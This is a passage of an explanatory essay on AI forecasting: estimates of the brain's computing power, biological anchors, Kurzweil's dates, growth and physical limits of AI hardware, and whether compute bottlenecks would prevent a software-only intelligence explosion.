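| Emulation of firing neurons | 10^18 | 200 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10 per cent chance of needing more | 10^21 | 0.2 |
| Emulation of electrical detail | 10^22 | 0.02 |
| Emulation with cell chemistry | 10^25 | 0.00002 |

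Unless intelligence depends on fine biological detail, the largest clusters already have enough raw computing power to run many human-level minds. A single chip matches Carlsmith's preferred estimate. On these estimates, faster processors would make such minds cheaper to run but aren't needed to build the first one.

The comparison is much weaker as evidence that machines are near human level. An instruction in Moravec's vision program, a signal at a synapse and a multiplication on a chip are different things, and writers assume the conversion rates between them. Chips also reach full speed only when data arrives quickly enough, so real workloads run slower than the table implies.

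Memory can matter more than speed. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. He could not store the strengths of all the connections, which would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so his program recomputed them whenever they were needed. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation of firing neurons would need 8,000 terabytes of memory. If each of the 200,000 chips had 100 gigabytes of fast memory, the cluster would have 20,000 terabytes, enough for two such emulations rather than the 200 in the table.

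Most importantly, a skilled machine needs the right program as well as computing power. Without that program, every machine in the cluster could run perfectly and still produce nothing useful. In modern AI, the program comes from training.

### Training a mind and running one

A model has to run an enormous number of times while it learns. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A company's computers might therefore be able to run a human-level model but not train one. Moravec expected something like this in 1998. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the result to every robot.

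In 2020, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of the time, to train AI that could transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She drew on Carlsmith's work on the brain and based her estimates on comparisons with biology, which she called biological anchors. The lowest anchor is the computation one person's brain performs as the person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP. The highest is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP.

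Her other anchors fall between these extremes. For one, she assumes that a model needs about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has units of information. For three more, she assumes a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimates how many training examples it would need, based on experience with machine learning. These three differ in how long the model must act before it gets feedback, from a second to months, and longer waits mean that training takes much more computing.

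At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster of 200,000 chips would perform the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing in about three and a half hours, and the 10^41 FLOP of evolution in about 40 trillion years. Training runs lasting months have passed the upbringing figure, the lowest anchor, many times over, yet machines still need far more practice at driving than LeCun's 17-year-olds. Either present algorithms learn much less from each operation than a child does, or evolution gives children a head start that the lowest anchor leaves out. Both explanations suggest that better software could replace a great deal of hardware.

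Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to get a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and that training might work with quicker feedback than she had assumed. Davidson later replaced her single threshold with gradual automation, in which AI takes over easy tasks with much less training compute than the hardest ones require.

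Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021, arguing that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needed is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The lowest and highest anchors differ by seventeen powers of ten, which partly supports him. Figures based on 2020 algorithms also go out of date. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six years of progress lowers each figure about 700-fold, which matters a lot for the lower anchors but hardly at all for the highest.

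### Kurzweil's arithmetic for 2045

Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, are sixteen years apart because he required far more computing power for the singularity than for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from his book. He expected the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computing by 2030, and expected $1,000 to buy about 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s:

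new capacity in one year: 10^26 × (10^12 ÷ 10^3) = 10^35 calculations per second

all human brains: 10^10 people × 10^16 = 10^26 calculations per second

ratio: 10^35 ÷ 10^26 = 10^9, or a billion

The billion comes from comparing one year's production of new hardware, rather than all hardware in use, with the capacity of all living people. AI Impacts notes this mismatch but thinks it makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

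A bigger problem is the choice of a billion as the threshold, since a thousand or a trillion would be as easy to defend and would give a different year. On Kurzweil's figures, the computing capacity produced in a single year would already match that of all human brains by the early 2030s. He held that this would not yet expand human intelligence enough to count as a singularity, but AI Impacts finds it unclear why it would not cause a profound disruption.

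The calculation also depends on very fast progress. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, so a further billionfold gain by 2045 would take a doubling about every six months. He put the actual pace in 2005 at one doubling a year, at which a billionfold gain would take thirty years and arrive in the early 2060s. At today's chip speeds, producing 10^35 calculations per second of capacity in a year would take 10^20 chips, more than ten billion for every person alive.

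Kurzweil has kept both dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. According to the publisher's summary of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of this decade, and people who connect their brains to it will be a million times as intelligent by 2045. In 2005 his figure was a billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but if he had calculated the 2045 date from the multiple, dividing it by a thousand should have changed the date.

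### How the hardware forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s: a supercomputer with 10^12 operations per second in about 20 years, given funding like that of the weapons laboratories | Right. The fastest machine performed 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s: 10^13 for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Right, and cautious. A chip at about that price performed up to 10^14 in 2020 |
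| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 in a home computer before 2030 | Plausible. In 2020, $1,000 worth of the same chip performed about 10^13 |
| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer with 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 | Right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer with 10^17 between 2015 and 2024 | Right. Japan's Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 in 2020 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: 10^18 for $1 million in 2019 on one trend, 2042 on another | The faster trend was too optimistic. In 2020, $1 million bought about 10^16 |
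| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 by 2020 | Wrong by a factor of about a thousand |
| Kurzweil, 2005: working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | Wrong |

The table's 2020 prices cover only chips, at the low precision that suits AI, so complete computers would cost somewhat more for the same performance. Forecasts of what the largest machines could do were very accurate, but Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing an ordinary buyer could afford was not, and his 2045 date for the singularity depends on that forecast.

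When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power in 2005, Bostrom observed that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. He had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines that powerful, but 2015 also passed without human-level AI. Moravec had expected a delay. He forecast the computing power for the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence only by 2050. Bostrom's later essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* treats software as harder to forecast than hardware.

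Bostrom and Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. In 1998 Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for this by about 2012. He also wrote that backpropagation, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, did not scale well to large networks, but today's language models are very large networks that learn this way. Faster hardware helped to produce the software, as Moravec had predicted, but it did so by making an old method effective rather than by revealing how the brain works.

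Moravec's forecast of the order in which machines would acquire skills has also held up fairly well. He pictured computing power as a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 2026 AI systems prove major theorems, while robots, as LeCun points out, still lack a child's physical skills. The clearest exception is conversation, which chatbots became good at before mathematics.

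In 2010 Kurzweil graded his own predictions and found 86 per cent of them accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. His predicted date for human-level AI is still three years away. Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. By 2023 the computing power existed on most of the estimates above, but nobody had shown that they knew how to create such an intelligence with it.

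## How fast computing power grows and what limits it

Forecasts of the largest machines were more accurate than Kurzweil's forecast of the computing power $1,000 would buy. Someone with $1,000 gets more computing power only when chips improve, while a large company can also buy more chips. Using processor speed alone to estimate when AI will have enough hardware therefore gives a much later date than looking at what companies are building.

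### Why clock speeds levelled off

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years, which became known as Moore's law. The law describes how many transistors, the tiny switches in a circuit, manufacturers can fit on a chip at low cost. Fitting more transistors on a chip does not by itself make each one switch faster.

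The extra speed came from a pattern that Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974, now called Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses for switching follows a simple rule:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the charge a transistor stores per volt, and clock speed is the number of steps the chip takes per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of *k* and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance then falls by a factor of *k*, voltage squared falls by a factor of *k*², and the clock can run *k* times as fast, so each transistor uses 1/*k*² as much power. Since *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

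This ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size. At very low voltages a transistor does not switch off completely, and current leaks through it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites evidence that leakage rose from about 0.01 per cent of switching power in chips with features a micrometre wide to roughly 10 per cent in chips with features a tenth as wide. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks as before, power per transistor no longer falls. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip then also doubles the heat, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds.

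Processors in ordinary computers had passed 3 gigahertz, or three billion steps a second, by the mid-2000s. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, but it performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 540,000 per step.

### Parallel chips, shorter numbers and larger clusters

Designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. This suits neural networks, because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can work out many entries of the result at the same time.

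Chip designers also made AI chips faster by using shorter numbers. The number of transistors needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about a quarter as many as a 32-bit one. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones between 2019 and 2025. The H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Few such steps remain, because the length can be halved only three more times, to 4, 2 and 1 bits.

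The third change was to connect more chips. Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google trained a network on 800 graphics chips (GPUs) in 2016, and that Meta used 16,384 for its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. By March 2025, Colossus, the cluster Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000.

Jensen Huang said in 2018 that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times as fast in five years, when Moore's law would have predicted only a tenfold gain. A journalist later called this Huang's law. The tenfold figure assumes a doubling every 18 months. Moore's two years would give less than sixfold, which would make Nvidia's lead larger. But one of Huang's examples exaggerates the improvement in GPUs, because it compares a network that took six days to train on two older chips with one that took 18 minutes on a server with sixteen newer ones. Single chips have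 improved more slowly over longer periods. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate that would make a chip about 4.5 times as fast in five years.

Moore's law is in doubt. Huang declared it dead in 2022, and Intel's chief executive at the time disagreed. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that whether the law still holds depends on how progress is measured, since some kinds of progress have already stalled and others are approaching physical limits.

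### How long a thousandfold gain takes

Nobody has shown that a singularity needs a thousand times today's computing power, but the figure is convenient for comparing growth rates. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year:

years for a thousandfold gain = ln 1,000 ÷ ln *g* ≈ 6.9 ÷ ln *g*

A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, so one can also estimate how long it would take by multiplying the doubling time by ten. The price-performance of graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 25 years, compared with 20 if price-performance doubled every two years.

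Recent chips have done better. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of such uneven data are not much to extrapolate from, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and performs roughly 200 times as well, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is also a gain of about 49 per cent a year.

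Clusters grow much faster than single chips. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the leading ones became 2.5 times as powerful each year from 2019 to 2025. They attribute this about equally to more chips and faster chips, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing about 1.6-fold a year. Chips in leading clusters improve faster than chips in general because the clusters' owners buy the best ones. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

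| Quantity | Growth per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32-fold | 25 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 1.34-fold | 24 years |
| Speed of one chip | 1.35-fold | 23 years |
| Price-performance, doubling every 2 years | 1.41-fold | 20 years |
| Price-performance since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 17 years |
| Leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years |
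| Largest data centre since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 5.8 years |
| Compute used to train leading language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 4.3 years |

If a developer can spend more and train for longer as chips improve, the wait for hardware is between four and eight years. The claim that AI must wait decades assumes that the developer's budget stays the same every year, so that progress has to come from better chips.

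Better software can shorten the wait even on a fixed budget. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year while price-performance rises by 35 per cent, a dollar will achieve about four times as much each year, and a thousandfold gain will take about five years. This assumes that researchers can keep finding better algorithms without spending more and more on experiments.

### What the growth in training compute consists of

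Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year in data beginning in 2018, and Epoch AI has split that growth into three parts. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27 per cent of the growth, more chips for 41 per cent and longer runs for 33 per cent. Chips also ran at a slightly higher share of their full speed over time, but few developers publish that figure.

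If a thousandfold gain were divided in the same proportions, chips would be about six times as fast, developers would use about sixteen times as many, and runs would last ten times as long, so a three-month run would become a run of two and a half years. Costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $100 million now to about $22 billion after 4.3 years.

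Money has therefore mattered more than chip design. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for the period since 2010.

### Whether companies can keep building

Colossus cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if their trends continue from there, the leading cluster of June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. The buildings would add roughly $90 billion. On the same trends, a cluster a thousand times as powerful as Colossus would follow in late 2032. Its hardware would cost almost $900 billion, and it would need 33 to 56 gigawatts, depending on whether one extends the trend in efficiency or in power.

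So far, companies have built faster than this projection, in which the leading system would have the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips in June 2026 and one million a year later. By November 2026, the Colossus 2 data centre had the equivalent of an estimated 1.5 million, though its chips do not necessarily work as one cluster.

Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint. The largest sites are now approaching a gigawatt, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A company that needs 9 gigawatts could divide a training run among several sites instead of finding all the power in one place. Google reportedly divided training among sites for Gemini 1.0, as did OpenAI for GPT-4.5. This helps with local grids and permits, but the chips still need the same total power.

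The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.34-fold, the total would reach about 120 gigawatts by January 2030:

10 × (2.5 ÷ 1.34)^4 ≈ 121 gigawatts

That is roughly a quarter of average US electricity consumption. Supplying that much power is physically possible, but utilities would have to build power stations and lines far faster than they have in recent decades.

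Processor supply looks less restrictive, at least for a single project. By the estimates Pilz and colleagues use, factories could produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, and the largest cluster would need two million. Production can also rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, some 65 per cent more than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

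Memory could still limit the number of finished chips. An AI processor needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, and only a few companies make them. If those companies can't make enough, extra processors are of little use.

Money may run short before electricity does. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that in the third quarter of 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses generate. Companies can cover the gap by borrowing or selling shares, but lenders and investors will eventually want a return.

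The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power each dollar buys rises 49 per cent a year, so buyers must spend about 68 per cent more every year to sustain that growth. If spending grew by only 20 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase in the computing power sold would take about 12 years instead of 7.5. If spending stopped growing, it would take 17 years.

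### Why growth may slow after 2027

Training runs cannot go on getting longer. A developer who starts a year-long run today commits to today's algorithms and mostly to today's chips, and a competitor who waits a few months can start with better ones and still finish first. If *g* is now the combined rate at which algorithms and hardware improve, in logarithmic terms, and the finishing date is fixed, a run of length *L* achieves an amount proportional to:

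*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and price-performance rises 1.35-fold, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 per year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same figure, with a range of about six to fourteen months. It expects leading developers to reach the limit around 2027, but possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029.

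The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a thousandfold gain would take 5.4 years instead of 4.3. That slowdown would be noticeable, but the gain still wouldn't take decades. Developers could also compensate by using more chips. If AI made algorithms improve faster, the best run length would get even shorter, because developers would gain more by waiting to start a run.

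The largest data centres may also stop growing for a while. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site doubled every seven months from August 2024, but it expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites with the equivalent of about 3.5 million H100 chips or more should bring the record back to its trend by early 2028, if their builders finish on time. A flat record in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

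Ord also expects growth to slow appreciably from 2027. Growth has slowed before. Epoch AI suggests that training compute grew more slowly once runs passed about 10^22 FLOP, because they then needed large dedicated clusters, though it is not confident in that explanation. Growth in new computing power fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further decline, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

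### How much better present chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimated the best energy efficiency that the present kind of chip could ever reach. They add the energy used by switching transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the energy of one switch and *N* is the number of switches per operation, each of which charges one wire. *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire, *L* is the average length of a wire and *V* is the voltage. *Q* cannot be lower than the minimum energy for erasing one bit, which is a few times 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Reliable switching needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much. The other values depend on how small and simple engineers can make the circuits, so Ho and colleagues drew them at random from plausible ranges and calculated the result many times.

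The central estimate for this limit is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, but it is very uncertain, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. At the 1.34-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues measured, a 200-fold gain would take about 18 years from 2023, so this limit would not stop progress before the early 2040s.

The limit on energy efficiency does restrict how cheap computing can become. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips were free and reached the central estimate of the limit, the same calculations would cost about $15 in electricity instead of $33,000 in all, a gain of roughly 2,200-fold. A thousandfold gain in price-performance therefore just fits under the limit if electricity prices stay the same, but even with free chips it would require about 90 times the H100's energy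 efficiency.

These limits apply only to the current kind of chip. Ho and colleagues exclude optical and analogue computers, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy they use. All of these are hard to build at scale, and basing a forecast on any of them would be unwise.

Tim Dettmers thinks the useful gains will end much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complains that debates about AI often ignore "the physical reality of computation". In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he argues that moving data in and out of memory limits chip performance. Figures that Ho and colleagues collected show how serious this is. A 16-bit operation on a modern chip takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5, so fetching a 16-bit number uses as much energy as about 500 operations. Chips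 save much of this energy by using each number many times after fetching it, but not every calculation allows that.

Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI replied that companies badly underuse the chips they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his view that designing software and hardware together can bring another tenfold gain in performance. Large training runs reach about 40 per cent of their chips' full speed, so better software alone could make those runs at most 2.5 times as fast. The rest of Fu's tenfold gain would have to come from new hardware or work other than large training runs.

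Some recent data support Fu. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the nominal computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. But a tenfold gain is only one of the three needed for a thousandfold gain, and a company can make it only once.

Even if Dettmers is right, progress would not stop immediately. Faster chips have supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. If chips stopped getting faster, companies could keep adding more of them, but each doubling of computing power would also double the bill for hardware and electricity, so spending would become the limit much sooner.

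### Whether AI-designed chips would change the rates

AI already contributes to chip design. AlphaEvolve, for example, simplified a circuit for one of Google's chips. If AI made chips improve twice as fast, a thousandfold gain in price-performance would take less than nine years instead of 17. The effect on training compute would be smaller because only part of its growth comes from faster chips, so a thousandfold increase would take about 3.5 years instead of 4.3.

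Faster design would let chips reach the physical limit sooner, but it would not raise that limit. If energy efficiency also improved twice as fast, chips would reach the remaining 200-fold gain in about nine years. To go further, AI would have to make one of the excluded technologies practical, which is harder than improving a familiar circuit.

Once a chip is designed, factories must also make it and builders must prepare sites for it, and AI has so far done little of that physical work. Sales figures show that growth in new computing power has been steady or slightly falling since 2024. Any acceleration from AI-assisted design would appear in those figures late, because a chip that AI helps to design this year will not reach data centres in large numbers for some time.

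## Whether research can speed up without more computing

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so an intelligence explosion would have to run mostly on computers that already exist. AI running on those computers could supply far more research labour than any company employs today. But the same chips would also have to run the experiments, and people disagree about how much the extra labour could achieve without more chips.

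### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Moravec and others argued that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and the necessary software would probably follow within another two decades. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined this argument.

Faster hardware may not lead to better AI software. Sandberg's summary of a conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and that computer science had twenty times as many people, but that AI had not improved to match. One possible reason is that some research steps have to follow one another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand people working for ten, because researchers need the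 results of some experiments before they can plan the next ones.

How fast an intelligence explosion follows the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software was the last obstacle to building it. If it was hardware, the first such AI will use nearly all the computing its builders can afford, leaving little for more copies, so the explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If it was software, computers will have kept improving long after they were good enough, and whoever finds the right program can run a huge number of copies at once. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". He concludes that an early singularity would be gradual and a late one sudden, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

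Today's AI fits neither case neatly, because training a model takes much more computing than running it. A company might need every chip it owns to train its first human-level model. If Carlsmith's preferred estimate of the brain's computing power is right, it could then run one copy per chip. This would create a large overhang of labour but no overhang of computing for experiments, and any chip used to run an AI researcher would be unavailable for testing its ideas.

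### How far labour can replace computing

Economists measure this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much the cheapest mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a laboratory that minimizes its costs to use about 2 per cent more computing per researcher. If the elasticity is zero, the mix stays the same at any price, just as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road however much drivers are paid.

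The usual formula is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it reads:

research output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*K* is computing for experiments, *L* is research labour, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. *K* and *L* both equal 1 at today's levels. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product *K* × *L*.

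Now keep *K* at 1 and add researchers without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the computing term remains. Output then approaches a ceiling:

highest possible output = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

For an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 2, so even an infinite supply of brilliant researchers could only double the output of research.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
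|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Low and high elasticities give fairly similar results with ten times the labour, but results that differ more than a hundredfold with a thousand times the labour. A company could therefore see a sizeable speedup from its first automated researchers and still be close to a limit on further speedup.

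Having no ceiling is not enough for a runaway, because ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a fully automated loop accelerates on fixed hardware. In terms of the returns ratio *r*, their conditions are:

elasticity above 1: *r* > 1

elasticity exactly 1: *r* × (weight of labour) > 1

elasticity below 1: ideas must get easier to find as software improves

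At an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, *r* would have to exceed 2, so the loop would fade even with Chan and colleagues' estimate of 1.39. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves labour only a third. That cuts the effective return about threefold, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would let a human team of constant size set off an explosion without help from AI.

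### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, their choices reveal the elasticity:

ln(computing per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and companies used much more of it per employee. This baseline version gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make computing and labour good substitutes, so a fixed supply of computing would put no ceiling on the speed of research.

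The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing. As leading models get bigger, an experiment at close to full size needs more computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide each company's research computing by the size of its training runs to get the number of such experiments it could run. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

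Both results come from the shrinking share of research spending that went to wages. In the baseline version, computing got cheaper and took a larger share of spending, as a good substitute for labor does. In the second version, training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

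The data cannot show which version is right, and some of the data are very rough. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI put about 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true one stayed constant, because the error would change only the constant in the equation. But if the true ratio drifted, the estimates from both versions could be wrong, especially the second, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

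The baseline result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on output. With equal weights, 0.89 puts that ceiling at about 325 times today's output, though the standard error is about 0.1, so the true elasticity could easily be 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026.

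### The case for a bottleneck

The best-known case for a bottleneck is Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI. They accept that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they argue that research also needs data from experiments, so a software-driven speedup would last only until experiments ran short. Going further would then require the physical work of obtaining more chips.

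They take a rough figure from a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They argue that an elasticity this low would end a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the equal-weights formula, an elasticity of 0.7 caps research at about five times its present pace.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is what one would expect if experiments drive progress. But the companies' staff also grew quickly, so the pattern doesn't show how much computing and staff each contributed. Erdil and Barnett say it also can't show whether computing and researchers are complements.

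Their other evidence is that programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated much of research for decades without causing an explosion. A bottleneck could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that people still did the remaining work. They acknowledge that all this evidence is low-quality and conclude only that a software-only singularity should be considered unlikely by default.

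### Smaller, better chosen and cheaper experiments

In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software-only explosion, but thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to them. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Those studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, while AIs doing research could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

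A large number of researchers could also get more from each chip by designing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and improving all the code the experiments use. They could run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The closer the chips already are to full speed, the smaller some of these savings will be.

Davidson's most important reply is that experiments, not chips, are the scarce input. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed both to run experiments and to run AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many of each on the same hardware. Both inputs in the CES function then grow together, so their elasticity no longer matters and the condition for a runaway is again just *r* > 1.

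Better algorithms let researchers run more useful tests on the same computers only if the test models can stay at a fixed level of ability. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as good as the latest one, better algorithms improve both models equally, and the number of useful tests does not rise. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of possible experiments on models that close to the latest one has fallen over ten years. If those experiments were essential, he argues, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

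How much research can speed up without more computing depends mainly on how well small experiments predict large ones. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from models trained with a thousandth of the full compute can run a thousand experiments using the compute of one full-sized run. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Automated researchers might learn to predict which ones will fail, but today's researchers already have strong reasons to do so, and they still run large tests.

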